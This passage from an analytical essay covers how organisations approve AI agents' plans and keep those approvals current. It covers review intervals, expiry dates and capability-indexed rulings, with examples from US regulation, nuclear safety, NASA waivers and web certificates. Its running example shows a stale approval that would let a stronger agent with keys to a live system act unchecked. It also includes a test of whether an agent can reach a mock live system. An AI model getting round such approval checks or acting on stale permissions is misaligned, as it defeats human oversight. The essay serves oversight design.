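A method can reach a low expiry rate by blocking nearly everything, so Shraga and colleagues also compared performance in the sensor network. The mean score was −960 both with no horizon and with the full formula. Using the margin alone also eliminated expired approvals but lowered the score to −1,050. A fixed deadline, which rejected every approval above a certain age, lowered it to −1,200. Using the rate of change alone left the expiry rate at 23.9%. At least in this system, the two parts of the formula worked much better together than separately, and better than a fixed deadline.

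The approvals in these tests came from the mechanical rule, so every one was correct when made. Nobody has yet tested the horizon on approvals from a language model. In a separate check on the sensor network, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approvals from four language models were invalid by the time they were used, but some of those may have been wrong from the start.

The effect of age also varied between systems. In the sensor network and SimTune, about 48% of verdicts (approvals and refusals) had changed after one step, and longer delays made little difference. In mRUBiS, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. More frequent checks help only when staleness builds up over time, as it did in mRUBiS. If a verdict is as likely to be wrong after a day as after a month, reviewers need to check it at the moment of action.

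### From control steps to months

The formula also works for slower changes, as long as something measures the distance to the limit. For rulings that assume an AI can't do something, one possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many standard tests into a single scale of general ability. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

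Suppose a company always uses the highest-scoring model. On 9 June 2026 it approves a plan for Claude Fable 5, which set a record of 162.5 that day. Its engineers estimate that a model scoring 169.5 could do serious harm with the same plan. The margin is 7 points, so if the record rises by 14 points a year, the horizon is six months and the approval should last until early December.

Records rise in jumps, however. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 raised the record from 136.6 to 142.7, a gain that would take about five months at the average rate. A similar jump soon after the June approval would use up most of the margin in a day. Shraga and colleagues warn that their formula has this weakness. If a reading can never move by more than b per step, an approval with margin m is certain to last m/b steps. But the maximum is unknown, so their formula uses the recent average change instead, and an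 abrupt change can end an approval sooner than the formula predicts.

Recent averages can be most misleading just before a jump. Suppose the company updates v once a month, starting from an average of 1.17 points. After three months without a new record, v falls to 0.85, and the estimated horizon for a margin of 7 points grows from six months to more than eight. A new model then adds 5 points, and the horizon drops to about seven weeks.

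A more cautious company could use the top of a forecast range instead of the average. For each date, Epoch publishes a range that should contain the next record-setting score with 90% probability. In the data it published in September, the top of this range passes 169.5 in the week of 6 August, so the company would re-check its June approval after eight weeks instead of six months. This caution is reasonable because the range for mid-November, 164.5 to 174.1, is wider than the 7-point margin.

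Even a forecast range can fail if the trend changes. Before reasoning models, the record rose by about 6 points a year, so a margin of 7 points would have seemed enough for 14 months. On 20 June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6, which used up nearly all of that margin. Analysts can also disagree about when such a change began. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated growth at about 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

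The scores are also uncertain. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Epoch first gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 159, while Epoch's September data put it at 161.6. A revision of 2.6 points is more than a third of a 7-point margin. A general index may also miss the particular ability that matters.

Most companies don't switch to every new record holder, so the ability of the model they use changes only when they upgrade, and then all at once. Suppose a company had made a ruling for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, again with a margin of 7 points, and had then adopted each new Opus model on release. The margin would have run out with Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, almost exactly at the six-month horizon. But the first upgrade, after ten weeks, would have used up 5 of the 7 points. The date of the next upgrade is therefore often a better guide to when to re-check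 than the average rate, and the company usually knows that date in advance.

### What a re-review involves

A re-review is a scheduled check of whether reviewers would still make the same ruling today. A simple way to decide which rulings to check first is to multiply the number of times agents rely on a ruling each year by the harm a stale approval could do each time, and by the chance that the ruling is stale. Citation counts help estimate the first number. Suppose agents rely on Ruling 12 every night and on another ruling, about formatting reports, ten times a night. Ruling 12 should still come first, because a badly formatted report does very little damage.

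The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gave similar advice about old regulations in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). It recommends more frequent review where technology is changing quickly, where the original estimates were uncertain, or where people often complain or ask for exemptions. It recommends less frequent review where reviews are expensive or where people have made plans that depend on the rule. Some rules may not justify regular review because the need for them is unlikely to change.

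Reviewers then have to either check the ruling's premises or decide the whole case again. Checking premises takes less work. For Ruling 12, an engineer could confirm in a few minutes that the test servers have no route to the live system, or a program could confirm it every night. Many rulings also share a premise, so one test of how long the agent can work unattended might cover dozens of them. But reviewers can only check the premises that somebody wrote down, and the record of Ruling 12 leaves out both of the premises that failed.

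Deciding a case afresh can catch premises that nobody recorded, because the reviewer has to ask what could go wrong with today's agent on today's network. It works best if the reviewer sees the original plan and the current configuration but not the earlier outcome, which might influence the decision. It makes sense to check the recorded premises whenever the configuration changes and to decide the case afresh at longer intervals.

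It also matters who does the re-check. The Administrative Conference notes that the same staff become more expert and efficient each time they review a rule, while different staff bring other points of view and make the review more objective. New reviewers have a further advantage with unwritten premises, because someone who already "knows" that the test servers are isolated may not check, whereas a newcomer will probably ask.

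Finally, the reviewers record the model and tools in use, the tests they ran, any premises they discovered, and the date of the next review. If they write only "reviewed, no change", the next person can't tell whether the review was thorough. For Ruling 12, the most valuable result of an early re-review might have been one new line in the record, "assumes no shared keys with the live system", even if the reviewers had left the approval unchanged.

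The conference says an agency can review rules at regular intervals, or set one review date at a time and choose the next based on what it finds. The second approach suits the pattern in court citations, where a precedent that survives its early years tends to last. It is less safe for AI rulings that assume a model can't do something, because a ruling that has survived five reviews can still fail with the next model.

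### How long to wait between reviews

Frequent reviews are expensive, but infrequent ones leave stale rulings in force for longer. Let c be the cost of one review, λ the rate at which rulings go stale, and L the expected loss for each year that a stale ruling stays in force. If reviews take place every T years, they cost c/T a year. During one interval the ruling goes stale with probability of about λT, and on average this happens halfway through, leaving it stale for T/2 years. The expected loss is therefore about λLT²/2 per interval, or λLT/2 per year. The total yearly cost is

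c/T + λLT/2.

Lengthening T reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where −c/T² + λL/2 = 0, which gives

T = √(2c/(λL)).

Suppose a review of Ruling 12 costs $2,000 and λ is 0.5 a year, as in the sample of 50 approvals. Suppose also that the ruling, once stale, creates a 10% chance each year of a $4 million breach, so L is $400,000. Then T = √(4,000/200,000) ≈ 0.14 years, or about 52 days. Reviews and losses together would cost about $28,000 a year, split almost equally. With one review a year, the total would be about $87,000.

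Because the formula takes a square root, the company can work with rough estimates. If it overestimates L by a factor of four, it will review twice as often as it should, but this raises the total cost by only 25%. Cheaper checks make more frequent reviews worthwhile. If an automated test reduced c from $2,000 to $20, the best interval would fall from 52 days to about five.

The formula assumes that λT is small, so that a ruling rarely goes stale long before its next review. For Ruling 12, λT is 0.07 and the approximation is good. For a ruling with L of $5,000, the formula gives an interval of about 15 months and λT is 0.63, which is too large for an accurate approximation. In the exact calculation, regular review is never worth its cost if L is below λc, which here is $1,000 a year.

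It also assumes that rulings go stale at random times. If a model upgrade makes Ruling 12 stale the day after a review, the ruling will stay in force for another 51 days, at an expected cost of about $56,000. The company would do better to review the ruling just before the upgrade and keep the 52-day schedule for changes that nobody announces, such as key sharing.

A third assumption is that reviewers always notice a stale ruling. If they notice with probability q, the best interval becomes

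T = √(c / (λL(1/q − 1/2))).

With q = 0.5, the interval for Ruling 12 falls to 30 days. This result is reliable only if each review has an independent chance of success. If reviewers miss the shared keys because the form has no question about them, they will miss the keys every time, and more frequent reviews will only add work.

Lastly, L is an average, so it is a poor guide when the worst outcome would destroy the company or kill people. For those rulings, the company should first set a maximum acceptable period of exposure, then use the formula only to decide whether to review sooner.

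Staff time may also limit how often rulings can be reviewed. A library of 500 rulings like Ruling 12 would need about 3,500 reviews a year, at a cost of $7 million. If the company has enough reviewers for only 1,000, they can review each ruling only once every six months. Where rulings differ in risk, the cheapest response is to lengthen every interval by the same factor, so that the riskiest rulings are still reviewed most often. An organisation that keeps an unrealistic schedule will build up a backlog, and reviewers may then reach rulings in an order that has little to do with risk.

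### How scheduled reviews have worked in practice

Governments have scheduled reviews of their rules for decades, and they often miss the deadlines. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, a 1980 US law, requires federal agencies to review certain rules within ten years of issuing them. It covers rules with a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organisations. Reviewers must consider, among other things, how far technology and economic conditions have changed. But the law does not define "significant" or "substantial", so agencies have been able to decide that few of their rules qualify. Partly because of this record, the US health department adopted a rule in 2021 under which its regulations would expire if they were not reviewed.

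The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined nine agencies in *Reexamining Regulations* (2007). It found that reviews required by law most often led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do led to action more often. Agencies may have put less effort into the compulsory reviews. But they also had good reason to choose rules that were already causing trouble for their voluntary reviews, and a review that correctly confirms a sound rule has not failed. The comparison still suggests that an organisation should reserve some of its review budget for rulings that people are complaining about, rather than spend it all on scheduled reviews.

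A backlog of old approvals can take decades to clear, as it did with US pesticides. In 1972 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) four years to reassess the pesticides already on the market against newer safety standards. The agency could not finish in time, partly because many of the older products lacked the necessary studies. Congress dropped the deadline in 1978 and set a new schedule in 1988, and the EPA finished its decisions on the older active ingredients in 2008. For most of those 36 years, manufacturers could keep selling products under the old approvals. The EPA then switched to reviewing pesticides every 15 years. The first round was due in October 2022, and Congress later extended that deadline by four years.

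Nuclear regulators have had more success in getting reviews done. In many countries, the operator of a nuclear plant must carry out a full safety review every ten years. The United States instead relies on continuous oversight and on reviews when a licence comes up for renewal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) lists 14 subjects for these reviews, including ageing equipment, new research and experience at other plants. The agency chose ten years partly because many small modifications can add up to a larger effect on safety in that time. Chains of small extensions in a ruling library create the same problem.

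These reviews are easier to enforce because there are only a few hundred large reactors in the world, the operator pays for the work, and the regulator can demand improvements or shut down the plant. A company with thousands of rulings and a small review team has none of these advantages, although it could ask the team that benefits from a ruling to pay for its re-review.

A review can happen on time and still fail to check an assumption that the original approval depended on. Japan was already reviewing the safety of its nuclear plants every ten years when the tsunami of March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and led to three reactor meltdowns. Yet the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident concluded that nobody had systematically reassessed the plant's vulnerability to external hazards, such as tsunamis, during its lifetime.

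The closest parallel to a neglected ruling library is NASA's set of waivers for Space Shuttle components. A waiver was a formal decision to keep flying with a component that NASA could not redesign or replace. The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 4,222 components were in NASA's most serious category, which covered failures that could destroy the vehicle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36% of those waivers, or over 1,100, had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

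The board took the backlog as a sign that NASA was not actively monitoring changes in risk, though it did not blame the accident on an unreviewed waiver. NASA's treatment of the foam had a similar weakness. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to come off and hit the vehicle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable images. Managers came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem, and each safe landing made the next launch easier to approve.

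Even if only 1% of these waivers went stale each year, the review-interval formula would support a ten-year interval only if leaving a stale waiver in place for a year cost no more than two reviews.

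## Expiry dates

NASA's neglected waivers stayed in force because missing a review had no effect on them. A ruling with a sunset date lapses on that date unless someone renews it, so an organisation that falls behind on renewals loses its old approvals instead of keeping them.

### How a sunset date works

Reviewers normally set a ruling's expiry date when they make the ruling. They can choose a standard term or base the date on an estimate such as the validity horizon. After that date, reviewers and automated checks no longer use the ruling as grounds for approving a plan. The record stays in the library because its reasons may still be useful.

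The company has to decide whether the expiry date applies when a reviewer approves a plan or when the agent carries it out. An agent might get approval at 10 p.m. on the last day and work until morning, or an approved plan might wait three weeks in a queue. It is safer to require the ruling to be in force when the agent acts, not just when a reviewer approves the plan. A job already under way needs an exception, because stopping halfway could leave the servers in a worse state. The agent could finish its current step or restore the old settings, but not start anything new.

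A ruling is renewed only if someone asks, usually the team that relies on it, since that team knows whether it still needs the ruling and will notice if its work stops. Somebody else should decide whether to renew it. The team should have to show that reviewers would make the same ruling today, with the current model, tools and network. A lack of problems so far isn't enough, because space shuttles shed foam on dozens of flights and landed safely before a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia.

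Sunset dates differ in how a ruling can outlast them:

| Type of date | How the ruling can continue | Example for Ruling 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | It can't; the team must submit the plan as if it were new | The ruling ends on day 180 |
| Expiry unless reviewed | Reviewers confirm it before the date | A review on day 170 gives it another 180 days |
| Expiry with a limited extension | A senior manager postpones the date once, for a short time | If the review is late, the head of engineering can add 30 days, with written reasons |

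Fixed expiry is the hardest to abuse but creates the most work. The value of expiry unless reviewed depends on the quality of the review. A limited extension stops a good ruling from lapsing just because a reviewer is on holiday, but if managers can grant extensions repeatedly, they can keep renewing a ruling without review.

Expiry dates are also easy to evade if a library files every new approval as a separate ruling. Suppose each ruling lasts 180 days, and reviewers cite Ruling 12 on day 179 to approve another plan. The new ruling extends the old reasoning to day 359, and another citation on day 358 would extend it to day 538. To prevent this, a ruling that relies on an earlier one can keep the earlier expiry date, unless reviewers examined the new plan afresh. The US Department of Energy (DOE) planned a similar safeguard for its regulations in 2026. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE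 Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), amending a regulation would not have extended its sunset date.

### Expiring protections and expiring permissions

Most experience with sunset dates comes from laws and regulations, which usually restrain people. If a limit on pollution expires, factories may pollute more, and the people living nearby lose a protection even though nobody decided that they should. An approval instead permits something, so when it expires, the plan goes back to full review and the agent has to wait. This delays the company's work and takes up reviewers' time, and it creates a backlog if many approvals expire together.

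Unlike approvals, the refusals in a ruling library should stand until somebody with authority reverses them. If refusals expired, a planner could resubmit a dangerous plan every six months until a tired reviewer approved it.

Some approved plans protect systems. If an agent installs security updates overnight and its approval lapses, the servers go without updates. The company needs a fallback for such plans, such as an engineer who installs urgent updates by hand. Delays in renewal can also tempt people to bypass the process. An engineer waiting for a renewal might run the agent under a personal login, with less oversight than the expired approval required.

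### The health department's SUNSET rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) came close to putting sunset dates on most of its regulations. It issued the rule, whose name abbreviates to SUNSET, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration. Let E be the year in which the rule first took effect, P the year in which HHS issued a given regulation, and R the last year in which it assessed that regulation and, where necessary, fully reviewed it. The regulation would expire at the end of the year

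max(E + 5, P + 10, R + 10),

where "max" means the latest of the three. If the rule had taken effect in 2022, a regulation from 1990 that HHS had never assessed would have expired at the end of 2027, and one from 2019 at the end of 2029. Assessing the older one in 2026 would have kept it alive until the end of 2036. The health secretary could also postpone an expiry once, for up to a year, by finding in writing that the public interest required it.

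The rule covered thousands of regulations, with a few exemptions, but it never took effect. Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021, and HHS postponed the rule twice before withdrawing it in 2022. HHS (2022) acknowledged that the new administration had different priorities, so it was not a neutral critic of the rule. But more than 500 people and organisations had commented on the original proposal, and almost all opposed it.

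The department objected to the rule partly because of its cost. It estimated that withdrawing the rule would save $69.9 million a year over ten years, or $75.5 million with a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. These figures cover the time officials would have spent on reviews and the public would have spent on comments. They don't include any benefit from finding outdated regulations.

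Renewing approvals should take less work than renewing regulations, because the company can wait for someone to ask. HHS would have had to review every regulation worth keeping, including those that protect people who have never heard of them. An approval that no team wants any more can lapse without a review. The approvals that teams use every night will still need reviews.

HHS also feared that the reviews would take staff away from routine work. This objection applies just as strongly to approvals, because reviewers who spend the week on renewals have less time for new plans, which may well be riskier.

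HHS was separately concerned about harm from the expiries themselves. It concluded that the 2021 rule had misjudged how likely regulations were to expire, and so had never examined the confusion that expiries could cause. It also considered it unlawful to schedule thousands of expiries without looking at how much each regulation mattered to public health or how much people relied on it. Most of this concern doesn't apply to approvals of AI plans, because letting an approval expire normally removes no protection. But people may still rely on an approval. For example, a team may have built its working week around Ruling 12 and need time to make other arrangements.

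### Sunset dates for energy regulations

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14270, which required ten agencies and subagencies to add a one-year expiry date to existing energy regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America's Energy Regulations* (2025). The White House predicted that regulations without an extension would expire by 30 September 2026, and that agencies would extend only those that "affirmatively serve American interests". Agencies had to invite public comment before extending a regulation. Each extension could last up to five years, according to Mondaq's *FERC Issues New Final Direct Rule Implementing Executive Order On Regulatory Sunsetting* (2025).

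Agencies were supposed to have their sunset rules in place by 30 September 2025. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, missed the deadline by two months, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) missed it by three. DOE did not publish its rule until May 2026.

FERC (2025) set expiry dates for 53 regulations, nearly all of which had little remaining effect. Seventeen set out procedures for parts of a gas pricing law that Congress had already repealed. Another had been relevant only between 2003 and 2005. Several dealt with paper copies and standard forms of notice. FERC left out regulations it considered necessary for its legal duties.

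In December 2025 FERC removed the expiry date from one regulation on this list, about smart-grid standards, because someone had objected. In February 2026 it removed another date that it had inserted by mistake. The other 52 regulations were due to lapse on 5 December 2026, and no public notice seems to have extended any of them. We would learn little about sunset dates in general from their lapse, since hardly anyone was using those regulations.

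NRC (2025) was similarly selective. It concluded that the vast majority of its regulations fell outside the order, and most of those it chose were duplicates or procedures that nobody used. Its list included one substantive safety rule, which requires designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant. NRC argued that newer, broader regulations now cover the same danger. If NRC is wrong, expiry removes a protection, and the error may go unnoticed until an aircraft hits a reactor. When an approval of an AI plan expires by mistake, the problem shows much sooner, because the team that needs the approval can't work.

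DOE's rule would have covered 21 parts of its regulations, including those on research misconduct and the protection of contractors' employees. DOE withdrew it on 9 July 2026, four days before it was due to take effect, because of public objections. According to Foley & Lardner, one commenter complained that DOE had barely explained its choices, and that regulations would expire even if DOE never held the promised consultations or announced a decision. An identical proposal is still pending.

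This objection is strong for regulations, because an agency could abolish a protection by doing nothing. But automatic expiry is the main benefit of putting dates on approvals, since a dangerous permission should not stay in force just because no reviewer acted. The complaint about missing explanations applies to both regulations and approvals. A team that loses an approval should know why that expiry date was chosen and how to apply for a new approval.

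Organisations that choose which decisions will expire have an incentive to pick the ones they will miss least, as FERC and NRC did. A company could likewise put expiry dates on rulings that are no longer used and exempt the ones its agents cite every night. Its expiry rate would be high, but the expiries would add almost no safety.

Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) compares the federal order with Texas's much older sunset law, which dates from 1977 and applies to whole agencies. An agency typically comes up for review every 12 years and closes unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. By the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's own count, the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 more to other bodies. The commission estimates the savings at around $1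 billion since the early 1980s, many times the cost of its reviews.

These are the commission's estimates of its own work, and some of the agencies might have closed anyway. Most agencies survive, usually with changes that the legislature writes into the law continuing them. That may be the more useful lesson for a ruling library, because a team that needs its approval renewed has a reason to accept a new condition, such as a limit on how long the agent may run.

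### Why expiry works where cancellation fails

Cancelling an approval works only if everyone who might rely on it hears about the cancellation. Websites have this problem with security certificates, the digital files browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. If thieves steal a site's secret key, the issuer can cancel the site's certificate, but browsers still need to learn that it was cancelled. Checking with the issuer on every visit is slow and reveals which sites people visit. Many browsers also accept the certificate if the issuer doesn't answer, so an attacker who controls the connection can block the reply.

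A certificate contains its expiry date, so a browser needs only a clock to check whether it has expired. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of browser makers and certificate issuers, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate in steps. The maximum was 398 days at the time, fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

Even when an issuer can cancel a certificate, it may hesitate because of the disruption. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, found a software bug that affected about three million of its certificates. Industry rules gave it five days to cancel them all. At the deadline it left more than a million in place, because their owners hadn't replaced them yet and cancelling them would have broken the owners' websites. Its certificates lasted only 90 days, so the remaining ones would soon expire anyway.

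Copies of a ruling can spread. One agent may keep Ruling 12 in its instructions, a planner may have it as an example, and another office may have copied it into its own library. If the company cancels the original, it has to find every copy. But if each copy includes its expiry date and the servers reject expired rulings, nobody can act on an expired copy, even if they missed the announcement.

The very short lifetimes work less well for plan approvals than for certificates. A computer can renew a certificate every few weeks because it only has to confirm that the applicant still controls the website. No test that simple can show that an overnight plan is still safe. Software can check the recorded premises, but a new decision still takes a reviewer's time.

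An approval's expiry must also block the approved action, rather than disable a check on it. In 2017, hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax. They went unnoticed for weeks, partly because a certificate had expired on a device that inspected network traffic. The device could no longer read encrypted traffic, but let it through instead of blocking it. A permission system that ignores a ruling's date when its clock or database fails would likewise let actions through unchecked.

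### Bulk renewal

An expiry date achieves little if people renew every approval. The US Department of Energy's (DOE) emergency orders for power plants show how a temporary permission can become routine. Unit 4 at the Wagner power station in Maryland may burn oil for no more than 438 hours a year. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) describes three consecutive orders that let the unit exceed this limit, without a gap, from 22 May to the end of 2026.

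The grid operator, PJM, had to apply for each of these renewals, could use the extra hours only in specified circumstances, and had to report each use by the next business day. PJM had first tried to change the limit itself, but regulators told it that this would take a long time. Renewing a short permission was easier than settling the underlying question. A company may likewise keep renewing a ruling that people dislike but depend on.

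Renewal can also repeat an original mistake, since an expiry date prompts people to reconsider but can't make them change their minds. DOE ordered a coal plant in Michigan, J.H. Campbell, to stay available after its planned closure in May 2025, and issued new orders before the old ones expired. By the end of June 2026, complying had cost the plant's owner a net $259 million. In September, a federal appeals court threw out the first order, finding that there had been no emergency of the kind the law requires. DOE issued another 90-day order in November, on the grounds that the emergency conditions persisted (The Vanguard USA, *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*, 2026).

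A company can detect bulk renewal by comparing the number of refusals with the number it should expect. Suppose rulings go stale at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, as in the earlier sample of 50 approvals. The chance that a ruling goes stale within 180 days, or 0.49 years, is

1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.49) ≈ 22%.

If reviewers grant all 20 renewal requests they receive, the chance that all 20 rulings were still sound is 0.78²⁰, or less than 1%. This assumes that rulings go stale independently and that teams don't drop the stale ones before applying. If a reviewer's refusal rate is suspiciously low, the company can slip in a few rulings it knows are stale and see whether the reviewer renews them. It can also limit each ruling to two renewals, after which the team has to submit the plan as new to reviewers who haven't seen the earlier decision.

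### Accidental lapse

Useful permissions sometimes expire because somebody forgot or ran out of time. In 2019 the Texas legislature adjourned without renewing the board that licenses plumbers, partly because legislators disagreed about reforms. The governor kept the board running for two years under emergency powers dating from Hurricane Harvey. In 2018 an expired certificate in software from the equipment maker Ericsson cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2.

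A lapse that nobody notices can be worse. US law exempts certain small power producers from some price regulation, as long as their certification is accurate. Several solar companies changed owners and updated their certifications six to twelve months late. They argued that late paperwork did not end their status. As Crowell & Moring's *FERC Requires Refunds For Late QF Recertification* (2026) explains, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ruled that they had no valid certification during the gap and owed their customers interest on the money collected. The certifications lapsed because of a change in ownership rather than on a set date, but the companies kept selling power for months as if the certifications were still valid.

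When a ruling in the library lapses, the system should therefore stop the agent immediately and notify a named person of the reason. That person should also get warnings, perhaps 60 and 14 days before the expiry date. If the review is late for reasons unrelated to the ruling, a manager can grant a single short extension, as the health secretary could have done under the SUNSET rule. The manager should first check that the recorded premises still hold, because otherwise the extension could keep a stale ruling in force.

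### Bunched deadlines

Under the SUNSET formula, every regulation that was more than five years old when the rule took effect and that HHS had never assessed would have expired on the same day. HHS originally proposed a two-year deadline for these regulations and then extended it to five years, but kept a single deadline for all of them.

A company that adds expiry dates to an existing library of rulings can easily make the mistake of giving them all the same date. Suppose it sets all 500 of its rulings to expire in 180 days, and teams ask to renew 300 of them. Reviewers who can handle 1,000 cases a year decide about four each working day, so the last team would wait 15 weeks. Managers would be under great pressure to approve all the renewals at once.

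Spreading the first expiry dates over the whole 180 days solves most of the problem. Two or three of the same 300 requests would then arrive each working day, well within the reviewers' capacity. The riskiest rulings should get the earliest dates. Later renewals will stay spread out if each new term starts from the old expiry date. That way, a team that applies early doesn't lose time, and a busy week doesn't create a new cluster. The exception is rulings that share a premise, which reviewers can take together.

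### A 180-day date for Ruling 12

If the company had given Ruling 12 a 180-day date, it would have expired around the end of month 6. If the team had forgotten about it, the nightly changes to settings would have stopped, someone would have complained, and the plan would have gone to full review. Even if nobody had complained, the ruling would no longer have been in force when the stronger agent proposed its reorganisation in month 10. That agent would have had to rely on one of the four other rulings on server work, which require an engineer on call, or ask for a new decision. The a fortiori rule would no longer have required approval based on Ruling 12. Reviewers might still have missed the shared keys, but they would have been free to ask about them.

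If the ruling had come up for renewal in month 6, the result would have depended on when the engineers set up the shared keys. If they set them up in month 3, a careful reviewer could have found the keys at renewal, after three months of nightly runs under a stale ruling. If they set them up in month 7, even a perfect review in month 6 would have found nothing wrong. Ruling 12 would then have been valid until month 12, and the reorganisation would have gone through.

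On the earlier figures, the 180-day expiry date would leave this ruling stale for an average of about 20 days in each term. Reviews and expected losses would together cost about $50,000 a year, compared with $28,000 if the ruling were reviewed every 52 days. These totals leave out the cost of delay. If each renewal also held up work worth $2,000, the best interval would rise from 52 days to 73. The team could avoid most of that delay by applying for renewal a few weeks early.

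A 180-day term is therefore too long for Ruling 12 on cost alone, although the reviewers may not be able to review the whole library more often. A shorter term would still be a guess about when the agent or its surroundings will change.

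## Rulings tied to a capability level

A capability-indexed ruling holds only while a stated measure of the agent's ability stays below a stated level. It has no fixed term, so it can last for two years if the company keeps its old model, or end after a week if a stronger one arrives.

In the earlier example, models improving at the average rate would have reached the June 2026 approval's limit of 169.5 on the Epoch index in early December. But Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in early November, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A company that always used the highest-scoring model and expected the approval to last until December would have relied on a stale approval for about four weeks. A ceiling of 169.5 in the ruling would have ended the approval when the company switched models.

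### Writing the ruling

The reviewers need to record the configuration they are approving, the measure of ability, the ceiling, the events that call for a new check, and what happens if the agent crosses the ceiling. For Ruling 12, the entries could look like this:

| Part | Entry for Ruling 12 |
|---|---|
| Configuration: must stay the same | Write access to the test servers only; no login keys or network route shared with the live system |
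| Configuration: may change if the agent passes the tests again | Model version and its safeguards; tools; instructions |
| Measures | (a) The longest run of settings changes the agent completes before losing track, in any of 20 trials; (b) how often the agent reaches a mock live system when told to try |
| Ceilings | (a) 80 changes; (b) no success in 60 attempts |
| Events that call for a check | A new model version, tool or set of instructions; any change to the servers' network or keys; a night on which the agent makes more than 80 changes |
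| Result of crossing a ceiling | The ruling no longer supports plans for that configuration; the servers refuse jobs still in the queue; the plan goes to full review |

The ceiling of 80 comes from the log. The month 0 agent made about 40 changes before it lost track. An engineer who needs a minute for each change can still check 80 before the working day begins. Counting changes works better than counting hours, because a faster agent gets more done in an hour.

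These entries add two conditions to the a fortiori rule. Let k be the configuration that will carry out the new plan Q, and K the set of configurations that keep the fixed part unchanged. Let mᵢ(k) be the agent's result on measure i, and θᵢ the ceiling for that measure. Ruling 12 then requires approval of Q only if

P⁺ ⊆ Q⁺, Q⁻ ⊆ P⁻, k ∈ K, and mᵢ(k) ≤ θᵢ for every i.

The reorganisation in month 10 fails both new conditions, because the servers share keys with the live system and the agent can make 3,000 changes in a night. A plan can also no longer pass because information is missing. If nobody has tested an agent, it has no value for mᵢ(k), so its plan goes to a fresh review.

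Ruling 12 also still covers the month-0 agent after the upgrade if the company keeps that agent for this one job, on isolated servers. A sunset date would end the approval for both the weak agent and the strong one.

None of this helps with a premise that never occurred to the reviewers. But the reviewers of Ruling 12 had both premises in mind, and they would probably have written both down if the form had included a question about what the agent must be unable to do.

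Tests can also be cheaper than reviews, because one test can serve many rulings. Suppose 40 rulings depend on how long a run of changes the agent can manage, and the company tests this after each monthly model upgrade, at $2,000 per test. The tests would cost $24,000 a year, while re-reviewing 40 rulings like Ruling 12 every 52 days would cost about $570,000 a year. But a re-review covers much more and may find dangers that the test can't detect.

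### Choosing what to measure

A company could set its ceiling on any of four things, which differ in how easily it can find them out and in what they leave out:

| Measure | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model | One number, fixed before anyone uses the model | Safeguards, tools and later improvements |
| Composite benchmark score | Outside groups publish it soon after a release | Differences between skills |
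| Test of the specific dangerous skill | Closest to the ruling's premise | Dangerous skills that nobody thought to test |
| Tools and permissions | The company can read them from its own settings | What a stronger agent can do with the same tools |

Training compute is useful for deciding which developers should face extra duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ calculations. Training compute is much less useful for a single ruling. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A ceiling on training compute can't distinguish between them, so the configuration entry in a ruling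 has to name the safeguards as well as the model.

Composite scores can rank models in the wrong order for a particular job. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives overall index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A company that barred models scoring above 165 overall would have rejected Astra and accepted Fable, even though Fable was stronger at software engineering, the work closest to server administration.

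Epoch also revised these scores, as it had with Claude Opus 5. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166. That score would have put it over the same ceiling, although the model had not changed. A ruling that relies on a published index should therefore specify the edition, and reviewers should recalculate the ceiling whenever the scale changes.

Epoch has also compared its index with hand-graded work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two leaders in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) tested their successors for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The new models roughly tied on the index, but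 GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded work, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

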